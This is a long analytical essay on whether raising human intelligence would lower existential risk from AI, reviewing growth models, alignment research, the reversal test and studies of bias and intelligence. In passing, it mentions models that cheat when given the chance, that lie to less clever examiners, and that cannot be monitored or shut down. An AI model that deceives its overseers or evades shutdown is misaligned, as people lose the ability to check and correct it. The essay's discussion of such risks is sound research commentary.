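The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that both sides overstated the importance of the overall pace of progress. He expected economic, technological and social progress to level off long before the end of human history. If so, faster progress today would bring humanity to the same plateau somewhat earlier, with little effect on the very long run. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, adds that the effect of faster progress depends on how history ends. Faster progress means more good years if humanity will end on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, but it also makes the end come sooner if the cause is a fatal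 invention.

### When a faster world is a safer one

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned the dispute into economics and reached a conclusion opposite to Yudkowsky's. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe, and humanity passes through every level in turn. The total risk X is the risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

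X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The chance of survival is e^−X. Faster progress lowers X because speed is in the denominator. Suppose humanity takes 50 years to cross a stretch of technology with a yearly risk of 0.5%. Then X is 0.25, and the chance of survival is about 78%. At double the speed, the crossing takes 25 years and the chance of survival is about 88%.

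A speed-up would bring riskier technology sooner, but it would also get humanity through the risky period sooner. People living through it might well notice the first effect and think the speed-up had made things worse. In this model, stopping technological development eventually leads to catastrophe, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain in the long run if it stays constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

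The simplest model gives no reason to believe that later technology will be safe, and if it isn't, faster progress can't save humanity. In the fuller model, safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for it, because another dollar of consumption matters less to them and the future they stand to lose matters more. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, like pollution in some countries as they grow rich. It falls fast enough for survival only if the satisfaction people get from consumption has an upper limit.

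For illustration, they choose figures that give a yearly risk of 0.1% today and about a 65% chance of long-term survival. With these figures, a sudden leap ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the total risk over ten years at today's rate is only about 1%.

This is encouraging only for enhancement that speeds up everything equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how an unbalanced speed-up can be disastrous. In their example, technology makes the world more dangerous, while some protection improves over time regardless of technology, shrinking the risk multiplier as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 0.5, protection outpaces it and total risk stays finite. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The treaty in the race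 follows the same logic, and Bostrom's exception for dangers that call for slow learning is similar.

Their result also weakens for step risks, which on Bostrom's account may include the arrival of superintelligence. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of killing everyone, humanity faces the same total risk however fast it invents things. If inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together, faster invention increases the total risk, at least where governments don't respond with more care.

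Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments buy the right amount of safety for their wealth, though they admit this may be false. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, one participant objected that countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Another noticed that the graphs covered hundreds of years. Over the next century alone, the period that matters most to people who expect superintelligence soon, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction.

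Later work has not settled the question. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version concludes that if some risky technology already exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a world run by advanced AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, where faster growth increases the yearly risk. Both results can be right because they rest on different assumptions about whether growth also funds protection.

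In these models, a faster world isn't necessarily more dangerous, which answers one objection to enhancement. But the models don't show how much enhancement would speed up safety work relative to dangerous work, because they don't distinguish people who build AI from people who try to control it.

### Red and Blue research

Benson-Tilsen does consider safety work and dangerous work separately and, despite favouring enhancement, makes a detailed case that the dangerous work would gain more. *HIA and X-risk part 2* divides capabilities research into two loose types. "Red" research uses very large training runs to scale up ideas that already work, with a great deal of money and publicity. "Blue" research is the search for new ideas about how minds could work. Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, but Blue research does more to bring AGI closer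 in the long run.

Enhancement would probably give Blue research a bigger direct boost than Red research, because Blue research depends more on difficult ideas and less on chips. This complicates Bostrom's comparison, which contrasts the control problem with AI development by trial and error, roughly Red research. Whatever makes talent valuable for alignment may make it nearly as valuable for Blue research, which also needs insight. There are also many more Blue researchers than alignment researchers. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a few hard new ideas might connect small Blue groups now working apart, so that they start to build on one another's results.

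Blue research is also harder to stop. A government can find a large data centre from its power supply and chip orders, but two theorists with ordinary computers are almost impossible to find. A treaty that covered only Red research might work today but fail in a world with many more brilliant theorists.

Red research would speed up less directly, though money and status would draw many of the enhanced people to it. It might also speed up before any enhanced person started work. Companies that feared being overtaken or stopped by enhanced rivals would have a reason to finish first. So would a government that saw another country enhancing its citizens without sharing the method.

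Regulation might hardly speed up, because much of it consists of explaining the danger to people and giving them time to understand it. Most adults alive when enhancement arrives would not be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to tax evasion and film piracy, where people who break the rules can act faster than those who enforce them.

Greater intelligence could also slow dangerous work. *HIA and X-risk part 1* suggests that a world with millions of geniuses already curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI for the same benefits. This might weaken the public case for building AGI, but a company that expects to profit from AGI would still want to build it. Benson-Tilsen also hopes that more intelligent AI developers would understand the danger and stop, but that depends on whether intelligence improves foresight.

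### Why alignment may make poor use of extra talent

Benson-Tilsen's more troubling argument is that alignment research is harder to advance than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can always work on whatever current systems do badly, and they can run many experiments that show what works. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems appear only in real AGI, so today's experiments reveal little about them, and researchers often don't yet know which questions to ask. Advances in neighbouring fields, such as faster computers or a new idea from neuroscience, may help someone build a mind of some sort but are much less likely to help someone build a safe one.

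Discoveries also build on each other more easily in capabilities research than in alignment. A new training method works with many existing designs and data sets, so one discovery opens up several others. In alignment, a discovery is often a reason why some approach cannot work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the study of P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of strategies cannot settle the question, and a newcomer who hasn't learned these results will probably waste years on one of them. If alignment is similar, a thousand bright newcomers would mostly repeat one another's mistakes, whereas in capabilities research they could each try something different.

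Finally, alignment may depend more on traits that IQ tests hardly measure. Researchers have to look for flaws in their own favourite ideas, stay patient when results don't come, and drop fascinating questions that don't help. If these traits didn't improve along with intelligence, they would limit what extra intelligence could achieve, just as waiting for chips limits AI development. This is the least certain of Benson-Tilsen's points, because nobody has measured what makes a good alignment researcher.

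Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen both think that experiments can teach alignment researchers little in advance, but they draw opposite conclusions. Bostrom infers that talent matters more in alignment, since nothing can replace it. Benson-Tilsen infers, in this essay at least, that extra talent achieves less, since researchers have so little to work with. In the earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen agreed with Bostrom, arguing that only the people trying to control AGI have to get the theory right first, because they would not survive failing to control a working one, whereas developers whose AGI doesn't work can usually try again.

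### The top of the ability range

The two conclusions are compatible if they are about different people. Adding many fairly able researchers would mostly help capabilities, which has plenty of work for them. A few extraordinary researchers might help alignment more, if the problem needs insights that fairly able people would not reach no matter how many worked on it. Benson-Tilsen ends the comparison by suggesting that alignment gains most from enhancement that produces extremely smart people.

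The shape of the IQ distribution is a reason to think enhancement would help safety work more. If scores follow the usual bell curve and everyone gains 30 points, the share of people above 130 would rise from about 2.3% to 50%, or 22 times. The share above 160 would rise from about one in 32,000 to one in 44, or about 700 times. If ordinary capabilities research draws on everyone above 130 and alignment only on people above 160, the supply of talent for alignment would grow more than thirty times as much as the supply for capabilities research.

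The calculation is fragile because tests are unreliable at such high scores, and an enhanced person who scores 160 might not resemble the rare people who do so today. If Muehlhauser was right, solving alignment does not require such people. They could also choose Blue research, which would gain from the same 700-fold increase. So even if only people at the very top of the range can solve alignment, enhancement favours safety only if enough of them want to work on it.

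Enhancement that raised only the middle of the range would be worse. If it lifted average people to an IQ of 130 but did little for those already near the top, capabilities research would gain many competent recruits, while alignment research would gain few of the people it most needed. Advocates of enhancement for the sake of AI safety therefore have reason to care more about whether a method extends the top of the range than about how much it raises the average.

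### How far alignment has become an experimental science

Bostrom's comparison also depends on a description of alignment research from 2014, when the field was mostly theory because nobody had an AI system that resembled the ones he worried about. In 2025 and 2026, many alignment researchers were instead running experiments. They trained models with deliberate flaws to see whether their methods could find the flaws, examined models' internal workings, and tested how models behaved when they had a chance to cheat.

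AI safety research now competes with AI development for the same computer chips. Safety research here means alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its chips among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the paper's main scenario, half of the company's computing power goes to capabilities research and 5% to safety. Where a shortage of chips is holding back safety research, moving chips to it may help more than making the researchers smarter.

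Gan's example also shows how much depends on the productivity of safety research. In the scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the regulator allows, so safety researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months even if they get every chip the company has, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months the regulator permits. They would need about 34 months, and miss the deadline, if their research were half as productive, but less than nine if smarter researchers doubled its productivity. These figures come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but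 this is also a judgement.

So many experiments are under way that Bostrom's claim that trial and error plays little part no longer describes most of the field. It may still describe the most important part of the problem. A method that catches lies in a model less clever than its examiners may fail on a cleverer one, and no experiment on the weaker model can rule this out. Benson-Tilsen would expect many such failures. Gan assumes that lessons learned on one model keep protecting people from later, stronger ones, and finds that a safe schedule is harder to guarantee if those lessons lose their value.

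If the lessons do carry over, alignment has become more like capabilities research, in that moderately able people can make progress, and so can AI systems that run experiments for them. The ratio of the two speed-ups would then probably be closer to 1, and too low for control to catch up. If the lessons do not carry over, researchers will need theory for whatever experiments cannot reach, and exceptional people could matter as much as Bostrom thought. The case for using enhancement to solve alignment is therefore strongest if much of today's experimental work does not apply to superintelligence.

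## Whether the present level of intelligence is the safest one

Nobody has measured how much enhancement would speed up safety work or dangerous work. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to argue about enhancement without such measurements. They assumed a safe and affordable method and asked whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Extinction was only one of the consequences they considered. Other writers have since applied their argument to existential risk alone, where it is weaker.

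### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study of the bias, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, about 60% chose the service they already had, and only 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58% chose the service they already had, and 6% chose the more reliable one. Some of these choices may have been sensible, since a household used to power cuts may own a generator, but further experiments have ruled out many explanations other than bias, such as the cost of switching.

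They look for the same bias in the enhancement debate by considering the opposite change. Most people who think that raising intelligence would be bad on balance presumably think that lowering it would be bad too. If so, they must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Intelligence could take a wide range of values, and very few would be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if humanity were at one. Anyone who believes that it is should give a reason, and without one it is fair to suspect bias.

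Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait at its present level. Making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of today's height. People can also pass the test by wanting the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever child they get, and he seems to believe that parents already control too much.

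Evolution can also give a reason to think that the present level of intelligence is best. Natural selection has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that it has done the same for intelligence. A larger brain once required food that people could not spare and made birth more dangerous, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased both limits. The evolutionary argument is even weaker for existential risk, because natural selection has not had time to adapt human intelligence to handling nuclear weapons safely.

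### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a second thought experiment to account for objections to the change itself, such as its cost or the chance that it goes wrong. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the loss. Surely people should take it. Many years later the chemical begins to disappear, and their brains slowly recover. Because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than they were before the accident, unless somebody adds more of the chemical to the water.

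Adding the poison would be absurd. And if people should keep a higher intelligence they reached by accident, it is hard to see why reaching it on purpose would have worse consequences. In this story, doing nothing leads to higher intelligence, so a preference for leaving things alone no longer counts against enhancement.

The story is less persuasive about existential risk. People who refuse to poison the water are presumably thinking of health and freedom, and could refuse even if they believed a more intelligent humanity was slightly more likely to destroy itself. The gain is also small and slow. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of such accidents, each followed by therapy and recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's. They ask at what point anyone should refuse the therapy or keep the poison. Such a point is hard to name, but adding poison would seem just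 as absurd at every step even if the risk of extinction had begun to rise halfway through. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, knew of no philosopher who had applied the double test in a published article or book.

### Lead in the water supply

In the 2009 debate on LessWrong, one reader argued that accidents with nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI would probably come from fairly intelligent people who meant well, so having more such people would increase the risk. Another replied with the reversal test, arguing that if higher intelligence increases existential risk, lower intelligence should reduce it, and presumably nobody believes that putting lead in the water supply would make the world safer. Somebody answered that a person could believe it would without wanting anyone to do it.

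The example of lead makes the reply seem stronger than it is, because lead also damages attention and self-control. A population with less self-control might well be more dangerous, regardless of any change in its intelligence. A fairer example would be a pill that made people worse at solving problems and changed nothing else. It is much less obvious that such a pill would make the world more dangerous.

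*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives the argument in three steps. Making many people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest. Therefore, raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. Benson-Tilsen calls this a proof but admits that it isn't really one.

One gap is the size of the change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that existential risk is lowest, at 20%, when the average IQ is 115, and that it rises with the square of the distance from that point:

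risk = 20% + 0.01% × (average IQ − 115)²

| Average IQ | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| 95 | 24.0% |
| 100 (today) | 22.3% |
| 105 | 21.0% |
| 115 | 20.0% |
| 130 | 22.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% |

Both of Benson-Tilsen's premises are true in this example, since a less intelligent humanity would be in more danger and today's level is not the safest. A gain of five points lowers the risk, but the larger gains that advocates of strong enhancement have in mind do not. A gain of 30 points leaves the risk unchanged, and a gain of 50 raises it by ten percentage points. There is no evidence that the real curve looks like this, but the three lines don't rule it out. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum.

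### A less intelligent but safer humanity

An opponent of enhancement can accept the reversal and hold that lower intelligence would be safer. One LessWrong reader suggested that if nobody had an IQ above 100, life would be worse but existential risk would be drastically lower. This position fully meets the demand for a reason, since it doesn't treat the present level as special. It is also fairly plausible about the past, because a humanity without gifted physicists would probably never have built nuclear weapons.

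The same reader soon reconsidered, because nuclear and biological weapons already exist. Lowering everyone's intelligence now would leave those weapons in the hands of people less able to manage them. It is therefore easier to argue that humanity would be safer if it had never become so intelligent than that it would be safer if it became less intelligent today.

Another reader objected that such a humanity could never permanently escape existential risk. Even a low yearly risk adds up, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument against stopping technological development. At a yearly risk of one in 10,000, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 100,000. The objection works only if a more intelligent humanity could eventually bring the yearly risk close to zero, and nobody has shown that it could. One LessWrong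 participant doubted that it could, expecting smarter people to build a more elaborate society with more complicated problems and so more ways to fail.

For someone who cares only about the next hundred years, a less intelligent humanity might be the safer one. That position is harder to hold for anyone who worries about existential risk because humanity could lose a long future.

### Safeguards made for present minds

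A childproof cap on a medicine bottle works because adults can open it and toddlers can't. If toddlers suddenly became much cleverer, some would poison themselves before manufacturers redesigned the cap, and if adults suddenly became much less clever, some couldn't get at their medicine. The cap works best when adults and toddlers are about as clever as its designers expected.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* applies this reasoning to dangerous technology and presents it as an answer to the reversal test. The argument is that whatever ability society has to regulate such technology is partly adapted to present conditions, and a fast change in those conditions would disrupt it when regulation was already falling behind research.

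Bostrom and Ord ask for a reason to think the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, and the adaptation objection offers one. They think such an optimum would be a coincidence because they treat the best level as a fixed point that humanity is unlikely to have hit. But if society adapts to whatever level people have, the safest level in the short run moves with it. If the average IQ had been 130 for centuries, laws and safety caps would suit that average, and a sudden fall to 100 would be dangerous.

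For the same reason, the objection does not show which level would be safest once society had adjusted. One LessWrong reader imagined everyone becoming truthful overnight, which would disrupt the courts because their rules assume that witnesses may lie. The reader at first treated harm as the normal result of any such shift, but others pointed out that the initial confusion is separate from the eventual outcome. A society of honest people might work very well after a few bad years.

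Bostrom and Ord considered transition costs, such as new school curricula and rewritten tax codes, and replied that society would bear them once but benefit permanently. This is a good reply for costs like new curricula, but a catastrophe during the transition would end the benefits too. Suppose the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.2% without enhancement, while with enhancement it is 0.5% for 30 years as society adjusts and 0.1% afterward. Enhancement would then raise the total risk over a century from 18% to 20%, but lower it over two centuries from 33% to 27%. If the greatest danger is a single event, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and it falls within those 30 years, the later benefits would come too late to help humanity survive it.

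The strength of the objection depends on how quickly intelligence rises. Genetic methods that begin before birth would raise the average over generations, giving schools and legislatures decades to adjust. A small number of extremely able people could still matter long before the average rose much.

### Powers that outlast the skill to handle them

Persson and Savulescu could be right to worry about cognitive enhancement even if today's level of intelligence is not the safest. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their view that even the present growth of scientific knowledge is bad for humanity on the whole. If risk depends on the gap between people's power and their restraint, humanity may have passed the safest level of intelligence long ago, and raising it further would still be a mistake.

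Lowering intelligence, for example with lead in the water, could increase the danger because people would still have nuclear weapons but less skill to manage them. Raising it could also increase the danger, because people would keep those weapons and invent new ones. The present level could therefore be safer than either a lower or a higher one without this being a coincidence.

This also meets the demand for a reason, but it rests on the factual assumption that greater intelligence adds to people's power faster than to their restraint. One LessWrong reader argued the opposite, citing the Cuban missile crisis, when the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and, by some accounts, another officer persuaded him not to fire it. The reader described this as a smart man stopping a stupid one, but no one had compared the two men's intelligence, so the story doesn't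 show which view is right. Another participant thought that willingness to think through the consequences mattered far more than IQ.

### What the burden of proof can settle

Some reasons that meet the burden have little to do with extinction. *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a philosophy thesis, argues that the rich would probably get enhancement first and that this would be seriously unjust to those who could not afford it. Bostrom and Ord had responded to this kind of worry by asking whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. Their question does not settle the matter, because a person could welcome a little more equality and still reject brain damage as a way to get it. But unequal access bears on existential risk only if it leads to something like war or the seizure of power by a small group.

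Bostrom and Ord also argue that uncertainty is a reason to favour enhancement. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen science, music or literature, so it would have underestimated the benefits. Clarke replies that the enhanced tribe would have lived longer but not necessarily more happily, and argues more generally that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than its inventors thought. The example also doesn't settle whether greater intelligence lowers existential risk, because modern humans, unlike *Australopithecus*, might be able to deflect an asteroid but might also be able to wipe themselves out with a weapon.

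Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the reversal test can change a reasonable person's view. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that a small rise in intelligence would make humanity safer, a 30% chance that a small fall would, and a 30% chance that the present level is safest. If this person rules out the last possibility because of the test, the other two rise in proportion to 57% and 43%. Enhancement looks better than before, but it still has a 43% chance of increasing the risk. To reduce that chance further, the person needs evidence that a less intelligent humanity would be in more danger, and discomfort at the thought of lead in the water supply is weak evidence of that.

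## Whether more intelligent people foresee risks and judge them better

Bostrom's argument works only if more intelligent people are more likely to notice unprecedented dangers such as the control problem. His evidence was his impression of who had taken that problem seriously by 2014. Psychologists have better evidence about the abilities involved, because they have measured how often people of differing intelligence make known reasoning errors, bend evidence to suit their politics, and predict events correctly. Intelligence helps much more with some of these abilities than with others.

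### Errors that ability does and does not prevent

Suppose a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Officials tend to choose a cautious plan if they hear that it will save 200 of them, but tend to gamble on a riskier plan if they hear that 400 will die under the cautious one. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, tested university students for framing effects and many other classic biases in seven studies. They found that a large number of the biases had no correlation with SAT scores, their measure of ability. These included anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and the sunk-cost effect, where people persist with a failing project because they have already paid for it.

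In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able students did make some errors less often. They were less prone to denominator neglect, which leads people to prefer eight winning tickets in a hundred to one in ten because eight is more than one. They were also better at rejecting a bad argument when they believed its conclusion.

The design of the experiments explains part of this pattern. As Stanovich and West (2014) note in *What intelligence tests miss*, biases such as framing are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem. Someone who sees both versions can notice that they describe the same plan, and more intelligent people seem better at noticing this. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, a 2023 paper, mentions a study by Toplak and colleagues in which intelligence was the only significant predictor of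 resistance to framing. To measure one person's resistance, researchers have to show them both versions. People usually hear a real danger described in only one way, with nothing to suggest that another description would change their decision.

Intelligence helps people use statistics. Suppose a virus infects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every infection but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive is infected, people most often answer 95%. But among 1,000 people the test will find one real case and raise about 50 false alarms, so the chance is about 2%. In *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, Stanovich and West (1998) gave similar problems to more than 900 people, and those who adjusted their estimates properly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Anyone judging a warning about a rare disaster needs this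 skill.

Even on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, the correlation with intelligence is moderate. Stanovich and West put it at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. They also describe a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick, in which a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered that the ball costs 10p, though a quick check would have shown that it costs 5p.

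### How much a large gain might buy

If intelligence causes better reasoning and the relation stays linear, the correlation between them gives a rough forecast of what enhancement would do. With a correlation of 0.35, a gain of 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, would raise reasoning scores by 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 standard deviations. That would lift an average person above about 76% of today's population.

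| Correlation between intelligence and sound reasoning | Average person after a 30-point gain | After a 50-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Above 66% of people today | Above 75% |
| 0.35 | Above 76% | Above 88% |
| 0.54 | Above 86% | Above 96% |

*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) reports the highest figure, a correlation of 0.54. Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence, used statistics to extract a common factor from each set, and correlated the two factors. Some of the rationality tests had too little in common with the rest to count towards the rationality factor, so the figure does not cover every kind of rational thinking.

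There is a good reason to expect correlations from single tests to be too low. Many tests of bias consist of a few questions, and a person may answer them differently next week. If a test's reliability is the correlation between two sittings of it, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the bias test had a reliability of 0.4 and the intelligence test one of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023) lists tasks for 41 biases but gives reliabilities only where earlier researchers reported them. Some of the zero correlations may therefore be small positive ones that the tests were too unreliable to detect.

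More recent studies have had mixed results. In *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* (2024), participants answered two kinds of question that invite a mental shortcut, and about 60% made at least one error on each kind. Those with better general reasoning seemed no better at resisting the shortcut, although the scoring recorded only whether people had made any error. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* reports more encouraging results from two experiments. In the first, 112 people judged arguments either by their logic or by whether the conclusion was believable. In the second, 224 people answered questions using either statistics or stereotypes. When the two conflicted, abler people did better at answering from logic or statistics, and less able people did better at answering from belief. In the second experiment this held even under a strict deadline,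 so the abler people's first impression may have been the statistical one, rather than a stereotype they then corrected.

People who reason better about risk are not necessarily more cautious. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) combined 30 studies of people choosing between gambles and found no credible link between intelligence and dislike of risk. Earlier studies had found links in both directions because less able people made more mistakes, which look like caution when a test offers many gambles worth taking and like risk-seeking when it offers many worth refusing. Enhanced people would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but an AI developer willing to accept a 5% chance of disaster for a large enough reward might still accept it after enhancement, with a clearer idea of the odds.

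### Knowing when one is wrong

Avoiding an error in a psychologist's puzzle is easier than noticing one in a theory that took ten years to build. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers lack the second ability. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare today's researchers to alchemists. They argue that knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from merely believing that one knows, but alchemists couldn't tell the difference, and alignment researchers can't yet either. Scientists can usually recover from this mistake because experiments eventually correct them, but nobody would be left to learn from a failed attempt to align a superintelligence.

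Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might begin to find their own flaws and correct for them. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they do not. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar subjects. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as a sign that this is possible, since he worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

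If self-correction came with intelligence, people of high ability should show more of it than people of ordinary ability. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports two studies, the first with 482 undergraduates, that found no sign of this. The researchers described a series of common biases and asked each student how prone they and other students were to each one. Most thought they were less biased than their peers, and the abler students showed this blind spot at least as strongly as the rest, if anything slightly more. An abler student could have been right to claim less bias, but the students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

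Scopelliti and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Bias Blind Spot: Structure, Measurement, and Consequences* (2015). They built a more reliable questionnaire and found that it measured something distinct from intelligence. People with a large blind spot were also more likely to ignore advice, which would be a serious fault in someone deciding whether a dangerous system is ready to run.

Another way to study self-knowledge is to ask people how confident they are in each answer and check whether they are more confident in the right ones. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* (2022) did this with a general-knowledge quiz and a memory test. How accurately people judged their answers hardly correlated with how many they got right, at −0.06 for the quiz and 0.15 for the memory test. But people who judged their answers accurately on one test tended to do so on the other,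 with a correlation of 0.40, which suggests a real and fairly stable skill. The study was too small to rule out a moderate link with performance on the memory test, and neither test was an intelligence test.

Famous cases also give Yudkowsky and Soares little support. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and von Neumann favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, which would have been a dangerous way to protect humanity. Both men could have had flaws that someone two steps more intelligent would notice. But then the claim is about an ability that appears only above the highest intelligence anyone has observed, and Yudkowsky and Soares give little reason to expect it to appear there. They say only that such people "might" have it.

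Wisdom, in the sense that includes awareness of one's own errors, is at best loosely related to intelligence. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined earlier studies and found that wisdom was more closely related to openness to experience and to well-being than to intelligence. The results depended on how researchers measured wisdom, and many relied on self-report questionnaires.

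Benson-Tilsen replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even good values rest on an understanding that somebody, often somebody unusually insightful, has to work out. This argument is plausible for the person who first finds a wise idea. It's less clear that it applies to everyone who has to live by the idea, since a person may find wise advice easy to understand and very hard to follow.

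A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggested raising wisdom directly, with a "WQ" test like the IQ test, but recognized that this would be difficult. Wisdom seems easier to teach than intelligence but harder to raise genetically, because geneticists would first need wisdom scores for an enormous number of people, and no accepted test exists.

### Clever people and convenient beliefs

Benson-Tilsen predicts that more intelligent AI developers would be less willing to build a superintelligence that would kill them. Most leaders of capabilities research do not want everyone to die, so they would not want to build such a system if they understood the danger, and more intelligent people can work out consequences more easily. For example, someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood can see the first thousand cases of a new disease and know at once how worried to be, and how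 soon. Similarly, a sufficiently intelligent developer would see that a self-improving machine could not be monitored or shut down.

There is some evidence that understanding a danger of this kind changes what people want done about it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast taught Americans how exponential growth works, which improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). But a short lesson had this effect on ordinary adults, so the result is evidence for teaching at least as much as for enhancement.

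One objection is that clever people are also good at defending what they want to believe. In the best-known demonstration, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse, while of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since 75% of its users improved compared with 84% of the others, but the large number 223 makes it look effective. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see that the cream did harm.

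Other participants saw the same kind of figures presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and this time their politics affected how well they read the table. People were more likely to read it correctly when the data supported their political side than when it contradicted it, by 25 percentage points among those with poor numerical skills and 45 points among those with good ones. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people with good numerical skills used them selectively, checking the arithmetic when they disliked what the figures first seemed to show.

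The extra gap among the numerate has not replicated well. Emil Persson (not the philosopher who writes about moral enhancement) and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), using an analysis plan set in advance, and did not reliably find the gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand then tested the idea on a sample drawn to represent the American public and reported the result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023).

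Some of the original pattern may also have a more innocent explanation. A person who has read ten studies on one side of a question has some reason to look harder at an eleventh that contradicts them. If numerate people hold more detailed beliefs about gun control, they may check tables with surprising results more often, even with no wish to protect their politics.

The later results do not suggest that intelligence makes people less partisan, though the fear that it makes them more partisan now looks exaggerated. Stanovich and West describe myside bias, the habit of judging evidence from one's own point of view, as virtually independent of intelligence among students. The same research group compared more and less able students on 15 political questions and found no question on which the more able half showed less bias.

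Kahan and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in how people judge a large risk. For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), they asked 1,540 Americans how serious a danger climate change posed. People who knew more science were very slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.05), as were the more numerate (−0.09). These near-zero correlations concealed two opposite trends, since greater knowledge went with more concern among people with an egalitarian outlook and less among individualists. This was a survey, not an experiment, so the failed replications do not bear on it directly. Its results are evidence against the expectation that a cleverer public would converge on the right level of alarm.

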